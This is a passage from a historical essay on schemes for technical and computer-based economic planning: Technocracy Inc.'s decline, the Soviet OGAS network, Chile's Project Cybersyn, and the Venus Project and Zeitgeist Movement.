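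In the United States, where no ban applied, the technocrats did themselves more harm. From December 1941 they bought advertisements in about a hundred newspapers and time on 92 radio stations, asking Roosevelt to put Scott in charge of national defence. Scott said the campaign cost more than $50,000, and Publishers' Weekly put it nearer $100,000. Commentators who had thought the movement dead since 1933 were amazed to see it again, and most of them called it fascist.

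### The New Deal or the lack of a plan

Roosevelt's New Deal, a programme of relief, public works and regulation, only partly explains Technocracy's decline. Argyle gives a common explanation, that interest died down once the economy began to revive under the New Deal. But Roosevelt took office on 4 March 1933, seven weeks after the Hotel Pierre speech. By then the press had turned on Scott and his colleagues had left him. The organised membership then grew through five years of the New Deal. Roosevelt's policies help explain why the general public never came back, and why Loeb's supporters, who wanted reform within the existing system, found other places to work for it.

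The historian William Akin (1977), in *Technocracy and the American dream*, blames the technocrats themselves. He argues that they had no workable theory of how to bring about change, and never developed a political philosophy that could reconcile rule by a technical elite with democracy. The Hotel Pierre speech supports his first point, since Scott said as much to a national audience. The movement's growth in the late 1930s seems to count against Akin, because people kept joining even though it still had no such theory. The forecast probably explains this, since members could do without a strategy while they believed the collapse was a year or two away. After 1940 that became much harder to believe.

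The problem with democracy reached a crisis inside the organisation in the autumn of 1948, when 25 members, including several branch directors, signed a proposal for annual elections to the governing board. They also wanted headquarters to publish its accounts and the names of its directors, which it had always kept secret. Scott expelled all of them and at least 75 others, out of a membership of perhaps 8,000. A court ordered him to take them back. In a report posted to every member's home, headquarters argued that elections would create "a continuous political struggle for power".

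Technocracy Inc.'s members had taken the same course and accepted the same charts, but they still disagreed about money, secrecy and what the movement should do next. The organization had no way to settle these disputes except expulsion. About 600 dissidents started a group called Technodemocracy in March 1949, and many other members left. The movement was publishing eleven magazines at the end of 1948 but only three by early 1950.

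## Why did the Soviet Union never build its computer network for planning?

In October 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a programme that promised an abundance of material goods by about 1980. Industrial output would rise at least sixfold by then, and housing and local transport would become free. Unlike the American technocrats, the party could give orders to the factories.

Working out what to order was harder, because the targets set by Gosplan, the state planning committee, depended on one another. More tractors required more steel, and more steel required more coal. Gosplan's staff still used a 1939 type of mechanical calculator. In the 1970s the mathematician Viktor Glushkov, the leading advocate of planning by computer, calculated that managing the Soviet economy took about 10,000 trillion arithmetical operations a year. According to *OGAS*, an online reference page from the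 P2P Foundation, he concluded that the work would need 10 billion people without machines, since each could do perhaps a million operations a year.

In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev abolished the central industrial ministries and put regional economic councils in charge of the factories. This broke up established links between factories in different regions and made coordination harder. In *The OGAS Project and the Problems of Its Implementation* (2011), a Russian dissertation based on government archives, the historian Alexei Kuteinikov traces the idea of a national network to this reform. The network's designers hoped to restore the broken links.

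Computers had only recently become respectable as a planning tool. A 1954 Soviet dictionary called cybernetics "a reactionary pseudo-science" (Gilbey 2016, reviewing *How Not to Network a Nation*). By 1961 the party's programme treated automated management as one of the main ways to build communism. That October, in time for the party congress, a group of scientists published the book *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*. According to the historian Slava Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, they offered to build computing centres across the country to process economic data and suggest improvements to the plan.

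### Kitov's proposal to share military computers

Colonel Anatoly Kitov, one of the book's contributors, had already tried to get such a network built. He ran a computing centre at the Defence Ministry and had found Wiener's *Cybernetics* in a secret library in 1952. In January 1959 he wrote to Khrushchev, recommending computers for economic administration. According to Mamali's (2017) review of *How Not to Network a Nation*, Khrushchev never saw the letter, but it reached Leonid Brezhnev, then a party secretary, and the leadership agreed to speed up computer production.

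Kitov wrote again that autumn with a bolder plan. The armed forces would build a network of computing centres, and economic planners could use the spare capacity in peacetime, when the military would have little to process. In a war the centres would switch to military work. This was a sensible way to avoid paying twice for scarce machines. But Kitov had sharply criticised the Defence Ministry for neglecting computers, and a commission of that ministry reviewed his proposal. According to Gerovitch, the military replied that it did not want to combine military and civilian functions in its facilities. The party expelled Kitov and he lost his post.

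### What OGAS was meant to do

Glushkov, who became director of the new Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev in 1962, proposed a civilian network instead. The project went through several names, but historians generally call it OGAS, from the Russian for "all-state automated system". Many of the best stories about it come from recordings of Glushkov that his daughter made in hospital in January 1982, shortly before he died, which appear in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov* and other versions. By his account, the deputy prime minister Alexei Kosygin told him to start work in November 1962, and he visited about a hundred factories, mines and farms the following year to see how people ran them.

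His group finished a first draft in 1964. Information would pass through three tiers:

1. Computing centres and collection points at factories and other enterprises would gather economic data, such as output and stocks.
2. Regional centres in the big industrial cities would process the data from their areas and send the results on.
3. A main centre in Moscow would use them to draw up the best plan for the whole economy, and would answer questions from the government.

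Glushkov planned up to 200 regional centres and up to 20,000 local ones, connected through the telephone system so that any centre could contact any other. Suppose a factory in Kharkov ran short of bearings. Under the existing system, its manager would ask his superiors, who would ask theirs. With the network, an official could look up which factories had bearings to spare, and the planners in Moscow could adjust everyone's orders the same week.

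The scientists wanted a new state committee to run all of this. They expected it to release up to a million people from bookkeeping, statistics, planning and supply offices, who could retrain for jobs in production. Glushkov thought the full network would take thirty years. Kuteinikov puts the cost of the computing centres in the original version at 5 billion roubles. The P2P Foundation repeats an estimate of at least 100 billion, which may cover much more than the centres.

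Glushkov also proposed replacing banknotes with electronic receipts, which Mamali connects with Marx's prediction that a communist society would have no money. Like Technocracy's energy certificate, the receipts would have let the authorities learn much more about people than they could from cash. Glushkov also wanted the state to keep a file on every worker. He recalled that Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, advised him to leave electronic money out of the plan because it would only cause controversy. Glushkov sent the money proposal to the party's Central Committee separately, and nothing came of it.

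### How the agencies took the plan apart

Glushkov said that a government commission cut the entire economic part of the draft in 1964 and that the rejected pages were so secret that officials burned them. This left the draft with a computer network but without the planning methods the network was supposed to serve.

Glushkov's main opponent at this stage was Starovsky, the head of the Central Statistical Administration, which collected the figures that planners used. By Glushkov's account, Starovsky argued that Lenin had wanted the agency and that it was doing its job perfectly well. He had an obvious reason to say so, because if any office could look up a factory's figures directly, the government would no longer need to ask his agency for them. In July 1965 the Presidium of the Council of Ministers, the inner circle of the government, turned down the draft and sent it to the Central Statistical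 Administration for revision. Glushkov seems to have remembered the meeting as being in November 1964, so his dates should be treated with some caution too.

That autumn the government abolished the regional councils and brought back the ministries. The scientists had designed their network around regions, each with its own centre, and now had to deal with several dozen ministries in Moscow. Under the same reform, factories had to pay more attention to sales. This suited economists who disliked OGAS because they wanted less central control. Kuteinikov notes that official documents soon dropped the word "unified" from the network's name.

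The Central Statistical Administration spent two years revising the plan. Glushkov recalled that its staff counted the documents arriving at two remote offices, in Arkhangelsk and Nukus, and worked out how fast a computer would have to be to process them. They planned to do the existing paperwork by machine, whereas he wanted to change what information planners could get. Gosplan then drew up its own version, which would have given every ministry its own computers. Neither proposal would have automated the management of the economy.

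Meanwhile, the ministries went ahead with separate systems. Glushkov's institute had developed a standard system at a radio factory in Kuntsevo, and he obtained orders for nine ministries to base 600 new systems on it. According to Glushkov, only one ministry really did, because it had started later than the others and had little of its own to give up. The others kept what they had already built and in some cases just put the Kuntsevo name on it.

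### The Politburo meeting of October 1970

By 1970 the leadership was interested in the scientists' plan again. It had begun to retreat from the 1965 reform, Soviet industry was about to produce better computers, and the United States had launched ARPANET, the research network from which the internet later grew. Glushkov went to the Kremlin to address the Politburo, the party's highest committee. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* dates the meeting to 1 October, but Kuteinikov could establish from the documents only that it took place between 28 September and 8 October.

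Brezhnev, now the party leader, and Kosygin, now prime minister, had reportedly promised their support, but both were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the plan. P2P Foundation says that the Central Statistical Administration was to oversee the network and that Garbuzov saw this as a threat to his ministry. An agency with an up-to-date record of every factory's business would have known where the state's money was going before the finance ministry did.

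In the most famous story about the meeting, Garbuzov described visiting a poultry farm where a computer switched the lights on and off and played music when a hen laid an egg, and egg production had gone up. He said the government should automate farms like this one before it considered a national system. The story comes from Glushkov, who lost the argument and may have made his opponent sound sillier than he was. Starting with small projects that paid for themselves was a defensible idea. Glushkov also recalled warning the Politburo that the economy would be in such difficulty by the late 1970s that "we will have to return to this question regardless".

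The Politburo chose a reduced version. A decree of 8 October called for wider use of computers in management, and the following year's party congress endorsed more local systems but not the national network. The scientists got a new research institute to continue their design work, but not the powerful committee they had asked for in 1964. The historian Benjamin Peters considers the project "neither fully rejected nor approved" (quoted in Yee 2017, another review of *How Not to Network a Nation*). Kuteinikov is more positive about the decision because it put Glushkov's group back in charge of the design. The group kept that role for another ten years, and by the end it had given the ministries most of what they wanted.

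| | Draft of 1964 | Draft of 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Automated management of the economy | Information for existing government bodies |
| Control | One new state committee | Ministries may keep their own centres |
| Local and regional centres | Up to 20,000 local and 200 regional | 22,500 individual, 2,500 serving groups of users and 200 shared |
| Cost of the centres | 5 billion roubles | 40 billion roubles |

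Kuteinikov attributes the eightfold increase in cost to this compromise. The government approved the later draft, which was supposed to produce a complete network by 1990. Between 1976 and 1985 it built 21 of the main centres, serving just over 2,000 enterprises and organisations. In December 1978 computers in Moscow, Riga, Kiev, Tashkent and Tomsk exchanged data. The project stopped after 1987, when new laws let state enterprises make more of their own plans and the spread of personal computers abroad had made the design look old-fashioned.

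### Rivalry, secrecy or bad computers?

In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters (2016) argues that the network was never built because Soviet ministries and agencies fought for their own interests, with no effective rules to restrain them. The American government, by contrast, paid for ARPANET and got researchers to cooperate on it. The quarrel between the finance ministry and the statisticians fits this explanation well. So does the failure of the Kuntsevo standard, since ministries ignored a direct order and nobody stopped them.

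The comparison with ARPANET is less convincing. Yee points out that early ARPANET had no specific goals and was a plaything for graduate students, whereas OGAS depended on reforming the whole Soviet economy. Connecting a few universities threatened nobody's job. If Washington had tried to put every American company's accounts on one government network, the companies would surely have fought it too.

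Gerovitch puts more weight on the connection between information and power. A ministry that alone knew what its factories could do could bargain hard with Gosplan, and a shared network would have weakened its position. But the reformers needed ministry officials to approve and operate the network. In a passage quoted by *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), Gerovitch writes that they hoped to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". Secrecy was already routine, and the walls between Soviet departments were as high as those between the state and the public, according to *Chapter 1 Excerpt for Secret Leviathan*.

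Both historians describe officials defending their territory, but their explanations differ on what those officials might have accepted. If rivalry was the main problem, a firm order from the top about who would run the network could have solved it. If ministries were protecting their information, they would have welcomed computers but still refused to let outsiders see the data. Much of the evidence favours Gerovitch. Between 1966 and 1984, Soviet organisations set up about 6,900 automated management systems, of which roughly 3,200 belonged to ministries and other government departments. Even the party's Central Committee decided around the beginning of 1970 to have its own computing centre, whose history Nikita Pivovarov describes in *From the History of the Central Committee's Information and Computing Centre* (2023).

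But Garbuzov apparently objected to a rival agency's control of the network, which is closer to Peters's explanation. Nobody can be sure of the leaders' motives, because the records of their 1965 discussions were still closed when Kuteinikov was writing. He also suggests that the officials judging the 1964 draft had a simpler worry, because it proposed to move up to a million workers out of the offices they ran and into production.

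Peters (2016), in the conference paper *The Soviet Internet*, rejects inadequate computers as an explanation because Soviet military networks worked. Computers had controlled air and missile defences since the 1950s, so Soviet engineers knew how to send data between distant machines and act on it. Poor technology therefore cannot explain why the army refused to share its computer centres or why ministries insisted on incompatible systems.

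Technical limits help explain why the full network was so far off. A military network could have the best machines and do one job, but Glushkov needed thousands of centres to handle the varied accounts of an entire economy. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 computers, compared with 62,500 in the United States. Civilian users struggled with small memories, weak software and a shortage of trained staff, and a management system typically took five to ten years to design. Yee has some grounds for complaining that Peters's book hardly discusses Soviet computing and telecommunications in general. The government could probably have connected a few dozen cities in the 1970s if the agencies had agreed, but even then twenty thousand local centres would have been beyond it for many years.

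### Why factory managers hid what they could produce

Even if the ministries had given in and the machines had worked, the network would have depended on figures from factory managers, who had good reasons to misreport them.

Suppose a factory can make 120 pumps a month, but its manager tells the ministry that it can make only 100. The ministry sets his target at 100, and he earns a bonus by making 103. If he had reported 120, a late delivery of steel might have held him to 112, and he would have lost the bonus despite making nine more pumps. He also has reason to hold back in a good month, because planners tended to base the next target on the last result. If he makes 120 pumps once, he may have to do it every month.

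The planners knew that managers understated what their factories could produce. But if they added 10 per cent to every reported figure, a manager who could produce 120 and reported 100 would get a target of 110, which he could meet, while one who honestly reported 120 would get an impossible target of 132. The ministry was not much help to the planners, because it had to meet the sum of its factories' targets and was safer if they all had something in reserve.

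A computer network would have carried the figure of 100 to Moscow faster, but to find the missing 20 pumps, officials would have had to compare the factory's use of steel and electricity with that of similar factories. OGAS might eventually have made this possible, which was another reason to resist it. The economist Grigory Khanin, whose work Kuteinikov summarises, thinks officials feared that the scientists would discover enormous distortions in the country's economic statistics. Kuteinikov concludes that OGAS could have made accurate calculations but could not have given managers a reason to produce more. To do that, the government would have had to change how it rewarded them, and politics limited how far it would go.

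Managers also relied on deals outside the plan, and employed fixers called *tolkachi* ("pushers") to find supplies that the official system had failed to deliver. A manager with some undeclared pumps could swap them for steel. Entering the swap in the network would mean admitting to it, but leaving it out would give planners false stock figures for two factories. Peters says in ASEEES's *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* that the cyberneticians struggled to allow for such informal arrangements. These arrangements kept factories running when the plan failed, so a network that exposed them could have made shortages worse, at least at first.

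Managers did not object to computers themselves. Around 1960 Glushkov's institute connected several plants by telegraph to its computer in Kiev, which advised the operators on running a process. The best operators ran production unaided for three days, and then any operator ran it with the computer's advice for the next three. Glushkov recalled that results were better with the computer everywhere, that steel converters produced at least 10 per cent more, and that the directors demanded that he continue. He had left the operators in control because he knew directors would not trust an expensive converter to a machine they did not understand. The institute received the plants' data but had no say over their targets.

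## What did Chile's Project Cybersyn do, and what could it not do?

Project Cybersyn gave Chile's government a message network that helped it survive a national strike, and production figures that were days rather than months old. It never planned the economy, and most factory workers did not know it existed. A small team worked on it from November 1971 to September 1973, with far less equipment than Glushkov had wanted for OGAS. Most accounts of the project rely on the historian Eden Medina, who interviewed its members for an article, *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (2006), and a book, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011).

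### Why the government called in Stafford Beer

Salvador Allende became president in November 1970 at the head of Popular Unity, a coalition of left-wing parties. He wanted to make Chile socialist by legal means and began by nationalising industry. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining companies and 68 other important firms. Workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes, and Medina notes that fewer than a quarter of the firms expropriated in his first year had been on the government's list.

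The government sent a manager called an interventor to each new state firm. The coalition parties shared these posts equally, whether or not they had enough competent people, and workers in some factories refused to listen to an interventor from a party other than their own. The factories had also hired heavily. Output rose by 13.7 per cent in Allende's first year, but once the plants reached full capacity, extra staff lowered productivity. Wage rises had also increased demand, and consumption began to exceed production.

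Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, CORFO, held the post that dealt most directly with the daily running of these factories. As a student he had worked in Chile for a consultancy headed by the British management theorist Stafford Beer. In July 1971 he wrote to Beer to ask how Beer's ideas might apply on a national scale. Beer offered to give up any of his other contracts to take part, and CORFO paid him $500 a day.

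Beer had made his name by applying cybernetics to the steel industry. His Viable System Model, which he based on the human nervous system, divided any organisation into five levels. The lower three ran daily operations, and the upper two dealt with the organisation's future and general direction. Just as people do not consciously control their heartbeats, Beer wanted senior managers to leave a plant alone unless it had a serious problem it could not solve. This suited Chile's government, which wanted some central direction but not Soviet planning.

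In November 1971 Beer explained the model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and followed it easily. By Beer's account, Allende insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer came to the top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, the people," but the diagram still had the president in that position.

### The four parts

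The state computer company, ECOM, had four mainframes and could spare time on only one. Beer therefore planned to link the factories to that mainframe by telex, using typewriter-like machines that print messages sent over telephone lines. According to Medina, the telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that the previous government had bought but never installed.

| Part | Purpose | State by September 1973 |
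|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex links between factories, CORFO and the computer centre | In regular use |
| Cyberstride | Software to detect unusual changes in factory data | Working, but too slow for early warnings |
| CHECO | Simulation of the national economy | Experimental |
| Operations room | A place for officials to view data and take decisions | Prototype, never in operation |

Each firm on the telex network could send data once a day. The team sometimes persuaded managers to join by promising them a free telex machine, and even private factory owners asked to join on those terms. In May 1973 Allende told Congress that 26.7 per cent of the nationalised firms, which earned half of the sector's revenue, were now part of the system to some degree.

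Consultants in London wrote a temporary version of Cyberstride while Chilean engineers worked on a permanent one. The temporary version produced its first printout in March 1972.

The British engineer Ron Anderton was developing CHECO, the project's simulation, in England. The team tested it on national statistics, got poor results and blamed them on out-of-date figures. In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the statistician Cosma Shalizi assesses the project using Medina's book, in which he found no mention of any decision-maker consulting CHECO's models.

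The operations room is the best-known part of Cybersyn because of its photographs. It was a hexagon with seven fibreglass chairs. Buttons in the armrests controlled slide projectors behind the wall, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. Beer left out a keyboard because he assumed the men in the chairs could not type, and he wanted to remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery". He also thought large buttons would make the room suitable for workers' committees. Allende visited on 30 December 1972, sat in a chair and pressed a button.

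### One reading from a cotton mill

Suppose a nationalised cotton mill has joined the system. Engineers have visited it, drawn a flow chart of its production and chosen about five figures to track. One is the share of workers absent, which the Cybersyn team treated as a measure of "social unease". The engineers have set a normal range for each figure and decided how long the mill should have to correct a problem. On Monday 60 of its 400 workers stay away, which is 15 per cent, when the top of the normal range is 8 per cent.

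The mill telexes the figure to Santiago, where staff run it through the computer. Cyberstride discards normal readings, but it flags this one and estimates whether it is a single bad day, a lasting jump or the start of a trend. It revises the estimate as more figures arrive. If absence falls to 5 per cent on Tuesday, Monday was probably an exception. If it rises to 18 and then 21 per cent, the mill has a growing problem.

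Under Beer's rule, only the interventor would receive the warning at first. If he had four days to fix the problem, he might discover that a bus route had stopped running and arrange transport, and nobody above him would need to know. If absence was still high after that, the Cyberstride staff would tell CORFO's textile committee, and if the committee couldn't solve the problem, it would go to CORFO's general management. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom". A very short limit would let officials interfere constantly, while a very long one could let trouble at one firm spread to others.

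The staff did not follow the rule. Medina reports in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* that telexes from the project show the staff alerting the firm, CORFO's telex room and the project's Chilean director, Raúl Espejo, at the same time. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered sending results to CORFO without notifying the interventors. In either case the mill would have lost its four days. The factories' independence depended on an office procedure that the staff could change without changing the software.

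The warnings also came late. The first computer sometimes took more than 48 hours to process the data, so the team moved to a less busy one. Even so, Espejo recalled in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that data and reports took a few days, which the team called "almost real time". The mill's interventor might hear on Thursday that 60 people had been missing on Monday, when he would surely have noticed their absence himself. The team had to keep reminding managers to send their figures and had no authority to compel them.

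The same delay mattered much less to ministers, who had previously waited six months for economic statistics. After the October 1972 strike, CORFO used the telex data to produce a daily report for the presidential palace, with charts of production, transport and trouble spots. The figures were several days old, but the government could use them to follow the rises and falls in national output until the week of the coup.

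Nobody seems to have worried much about false figures. Shalizi notes that managers could have altered them to hide problems or get easier targets, and that this would have mattered if Cybersyn had become important. Employees at MADEMSA, which made electrical appliances, already had a reason to inflate the figures. Its interventor told Medina that they used the production figures as a basis for bonuses, a practice that had encouraged false reporting in Soviet factories. MADEMSA stopped work on Cybersyn after the interventor left.

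### The truck owners' strike

In October 1972 about 40,000 truck owners went on strike, initially to oppose a plan for a state trucking company. Shopkeepers, professional associations and bank clerks soon joined them. Strikers blocked roads and refused to carry food, fuel or raw materials. They received substantial money from the United States government, which wanted Allende to fail.

Flores set up a command centre in the presidential palace for about 35 people, including the cabinet, party leaders and trade unionists. Other centres handled areas such as transport, energy and health. Telex machines and a secret telephone network of 84 numbers connected them. Flores later told Medina to "forget technology" because the network consisted of "normal people".

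CORFO's telex room, with 20 machines running at once, became the command centre for industry. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. If a factory reported that it was running out of fuel, the staff would look for another with some to spare. They also tracked which roads were open and where the government's trucks were. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks that remained loyal. He also valued the written record because officials could review it and correct their mistakes.

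The left-wing magazine New Socialist lists "defeating the right-wing truckers strike" among Cybersyn's successes, and describes ministers as constantly in the control room. The ministers must have been in the telex room, because the operations room was not ready until late December. Workers also did much of what kept the country going, guarding factories against attack, adapting machines to new tasks and distributing goods directly to the public.

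The strike ended on 2 November with a political compromise, in which Allende took three senior military officers into his cabinet. Shalizi concludes that the telex network gained the government time and a stronger bargaining position, which fits the evidence better than the claim of victory. He adds that the government did not use Cyberstride or any cybernetic principle, and that telegrams would have worked as well. That is a little unfair, because the project had already installed many of the machines and CORFO's staff were in daily contact with the factories.

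Truck owners struck again in August 1973. New Socialist reports that the government delivered normal amounts of raw materials to 95 per cent of vital industry with only 10 to 30 per cent of the trucks. By then opponents were attacking the trucks, buses and trains that still ran, and 20 people had died by the middle of the month. Officials could find out by telex which roads were open, but they could not protect the drivers.

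### Flores and Beer draw opposite conclusions

Allende made Flores minister of the economy after the first strike, and Flores had to deal with runaway inflation, falling copper prices, hoarding and a lack of foreign credit. Timely data on factory output would not bring in dollars or make hoarders sell. Flores still thought Cybersyn was useful, but according to Medina he decided it could not control problems of this size or change the structure of Chilean society. As Flores withdrew from the project, Beer complained that their relationship had "almost wholly collapsed".

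Beer was excited by what workers had done during the strike, and in December 1972 he proposed using cybernetics to regulate distribution and consumption as well as production. He had already designed Project Cyberfolk, which would put meters in a sample of homes so that people watching a political speech on television could signal pleasure or displeasure. A minister could learn from the meters that viewers disliked a policy, but not what they wanted instead.

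Some of Beer's colleagues called these ideas politically unrealistic. Early in 1973 he sent them the draft of a lecture that treated the Chilean revolution as a problem of control. Espejo telexed back that there was also "the problem of power", and that if cybernetics left this out, somebody might use cybernetics for repression. Beer answered, "I cannot write the next book in this one lecture."

Espejo's objection deserved a fuller reply. The truck owners went on strike because they opposed what the government was doing, not because information moved too slowly between factories and the government. Better information might only have helped each side fight more effectively. Flores therefore had the more realistic view of what Cybersyn could do in 1973. Beer was right that the workers' organisation had been decisive, but they had organised largely without his system.

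### Did workers gain control?

Beer wanted workers to control Cybersyn and to design the models of their own factories, since there was "no-one better qualified". The team drew up training courses and planned a simple operations room for every nationalised factory, with blackboards instead of screens. Its engineers had explicit instructions to work with the workers' committees.

Espejo writes that the engineers agreed on the key figures with both managers and workers. But Tomás Kohn, who modelled textile factories for the project, told Medina that engineers often talked down to workers, or ignored them and dealt with the management. He said they also tended to play down the project's politics to avoid labour disputes. In April 1973 Kohn wrote to Beer that he had not seen "a single manager really motivated by the central concept". Firms accepted the work as long as it helped them manage in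 the traditional way.

The engineers used time analysis, which American employers had developed to get more work out of their staff and tighten their control. Medina thinks the engineers may have unintentionally built this kind of factory discipline into their models.

Workers gained some control through the elected representatives and committees that the government introduced separately, and some by occupying factories, but none through Cybersyn. Medina doubts that putting workers' representatives in charge of the system would have been enough to give workers control, because studies of participation, including one in Allende's Chile, found that representatives tended to grow apart from the people they represented. The workers would still have needed a way to find out what their representatives were doing with the system's information, and to replace them.

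### A dashboard or a new kind of planning?

Medina treats Cybersyn as a case of political innovation leading to technical innovation. Chile was trying to combine state ownership with civil liberties, and the team looked for a design that fit this aim. The rule that a factory should hear of a problem before its superiors makes sense only as part of that attempt. Shortages of computers and foreign currency also pushed the team towards cheap telex machines and software that looked for exceptions.

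*Transitional programme*, a review of her book in the left-wing journal Radical Philosophy, goes further, describing Cybersyn as the means by which Chile would pass from private capitalism to a workers' democracy. This is a fair account of what Beer hoped for, but it doesn't fit the actual system, which most workers had never heard of.

Shalizi accepts Medina's facts and thinks that even a finished Cybersyn would have been a pioneering "dashboard", a display that tracks performance figures and warns of sudden changes. Managers and officials would still have had to find the solutions. If two mills reported a cotton shortage, Cyberstride could flag both reports, but it could not determine which mill should get the next delivery. Shalizi therefore calls the system a "non-starter" as a replacement for markets.

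Medina mainly explains where the design came from, while Shalizi judges what it could do, so their readings conflict less than they seem to. Medina also admits that without the working relationships Beer imagined, the same technology could have served many kinds of government, including a totalitarian one. In 1973 Beer was invited to build similar systems for the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa. Members of Chile's opposition parties wrote to congratulate him on the design, except for the worker participation.

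The software's later history supports Shalizi. Espejo moved to Britain after the coup and helped develop a version called Cyberfilter for companies such as Hoechst and 3M. Engineers in Uruguay later used the same forecasting method to track figures for the president's office. Espejo admired their work but regretted that they had left out the Viable System Model, which he considers Cybersyn's great contribution, and so had not tried to balance power between government and firms. He accepts that the operations room gave its users plenty of information but few ways to act on it. He writes that the wider vision of a democratic economy "remains a utopia today" because people do not easily give up long-established relationships of power.

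### What the coup ended

On 8 September 1973 Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Medina finds his reasons unclear, and Shalizi suggests he wanted to be nearer the telex network. On 11 September the armed forces bombed the palace, and Allende died there. Some of the team left CORFO's headquarters carrying project documents.

The coup stopped the telex network and the daily reports while the government was still using them. It also ended the attempt to bring in the other nationalised firms, for which CORFO had recently set up a directorate. Training courses for workers had hardly begun. With a few more years and better computers, the team might have cut the delay from days to hours, and more managers might then have bothered to send their figures.

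Other failures had little to do with the coup or computers. The staff had already abandoned the rule that protected the factories, many engineers were bypassing the workers, and the minister who had started the project no longer expected it to change Chilean society. Beer warned in April 1973 that the result might be "an old system of government with some new tools".

The new regime had no use for the tools either. Medina describes a member of the military stabbing each of the slides made for the operations room with a knife. Officers questioned the team and other computer experts about the system but soon lost interest. By 1975 the military had adopted an economic plan that included returning most of the nationalised firms to private owners.

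## Why did the resource-based economy movements stay outside politics?

The Venus Project and the Zeitgeist Movement stayed outside politics because their founders thought politicians could not solve the problems that mattered. They planned to teach people about a better system while the present one broke down. Unlike Allende's officials, who had factories to manage, Jacque Fresco had some buildings and models in Florida, and Peter Joseph had a series of films that millions of people watched online.

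### An economy run like a library

Fresco grew up in Brooklyn and was 13 when the stock market crashed in 1929. Shaun Yates's master's thesis, *Crime, Criminality & Social Revolution* (2014), traces Fresco's life's work to what he saw in the Depression. Shops were full of things people needed but could not afford, and his father slept on the street while houses stood empty.

P2P Foundation's *Resource-Based Economy* defines Fresco's system as one in which nobody needs money, credit or barter to get goods and services, and the earth's resources are the common heritage of all people. Automated factories would make the goods, many of which people would borrow. Fresco told Yates that a camera centre would stand next to the public library, with a musical instrument centre beside it, and that all three would use the same check-out system.

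*The Zeitgeist Movement Defined* (The Zeitgeist Movement, 2014) describes a day in such a city. A resident borrows a laptop, eats a meal served without a waiter, and finds a room for the night by phone. Before ordering dinner, he remotely repairs a power fault at an automated farm, because he has overseen the region's food production for about eight years. Someone must have given him that job, and his neighbours may one day want to replace him.

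Fresco took a good deal from Technocracy, including the survey of resources, the abolition of prices and the belief that technical methods could replace politics. He extended the plan from North America to the whole planet and replaced Scott's Continental Control of engineers with computers. He also dropped the energy certificate, which had set a fixed limit on what each person could take. The lack of a limit matters little for a drill, which most households use for a few hours a year and could easily share. But a library of shared goods would be no better than the technate at deciding who gets the flats by the lake.

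According to The Venus Project's *What is the role of Cybernation as Decision Makers?*, every decision would follow from a survey of resources, energy and technology, and computers could "arrive at equitable and sustainable decisions" about distribution. When people asked who would make the decisions, the organisation answered "No one does," according to the wiki article *The Venus Project*.

Suppose a city is running short of water. Engineers could flood a valley where 800 people live, or build a desalination plant that would take electricity away from the trains. Even if computers could do without prices, they could not rank these plans until somebody specified how many train journeys those people's homes are worth. A contributor called Brian made a similar objection in DJP's 2011 thread *The end of The Zeitgeist Movement?* on a socialist forum. He thought the movement confused policy with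 technical decisions and left it to chance who would enter the computer's information.

Fresco preferred examples in which almost everybody wants the same thing. In *Designing the Future* (2007), he pointed out that car accidents killed about 43,200 Americans in 2005, while lifts carried millions of people every day without colliding. This repeats Technocracy's streetcar argument, and it is a good one about safety. But a lift has its own shaft in a building whose owner has already paid for it. To separate cars in the same way, a government would have to take land and raise taxes, and many people would object.

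### Did Fresco really believe he was beyond politics?

Yates thinks Fresco called his ideas apolitical mainly to protect them. Common ownership and the end of money are old socialist aims, and an American who admitted this in the 1970s would have lost much of his audience. Yates also notes that Fresco put the words "beyond politics" on the cover of a 2002 book in which he recruited readers for his own movement.

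Fresco's answers in their interview suggest that he meant it more literally. Yates asked whether relying on the scientific method was itself a political stance. Fresco said no, because politicians say what people like to hear, whereas scientists had never called the earth "a little flat and a little round" to get along with everyone. Later he said, "Everyone should have access to information, not their own opinion." Information can settle a question that has a right answer, such as the shape of the earth, but the people in the valley could have all the engineers' information and still not want to move.

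Fresco claimed to have working designs for his automated cities, but Yates found that no outsider had ever checked them. Fresco said he kept them back because businesses would exploit them. The completed buildings at his Florida site did not test the idea, since the people there still depended on money. Yates also warned that the technicians who maintained the machines could become a new elite, and said that Fresco's only plan for dealing with resistance from owners was to tell more people about his work.

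The 1970s had already been a fair test of that plan. By 1974 Fresco was saying that the technology for a new civilisation existed, and there was an oil crisis and a stock market crash that decade. Yet his organisation at the time, Sociocyberneering, reportedly had only 250 members in 1979.

### Millions of viewers, an unknown number of members

Joseph found Fresco a much larger audience. His first film, *Zeitgeist: The Movie* (2007), attacked Christianity and the banking system and spread conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001, but did not promote the Venus Project. In the second, *Zeitgeist: Addendum*, released in late 2008 during the financial crisis, Joseph presented Fresco's ideas and ended with six things viewers could do, the last of which was to join the movement. A third film came out in 2011 and had 7.8 million views by June of that year (L'Hirondelle, 2011, *Zeitgeist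 Moving Forward*). The Marginalian (2011) listed a fourth for 2012.

Some of those views must have come from people who watched twice or gave up after ten minutes. The membership figures are even less reliable. In *The Phoenix Model*, an essay from about 2010, Enrique Lescure credited the movement with hundreds of thousands of members but said it was impossible to know how many were active. Ivysyn's *Anarchist Critique of TZM* (2017) repeats the movement's claim of more than 1,000 chapters in 70 countries.

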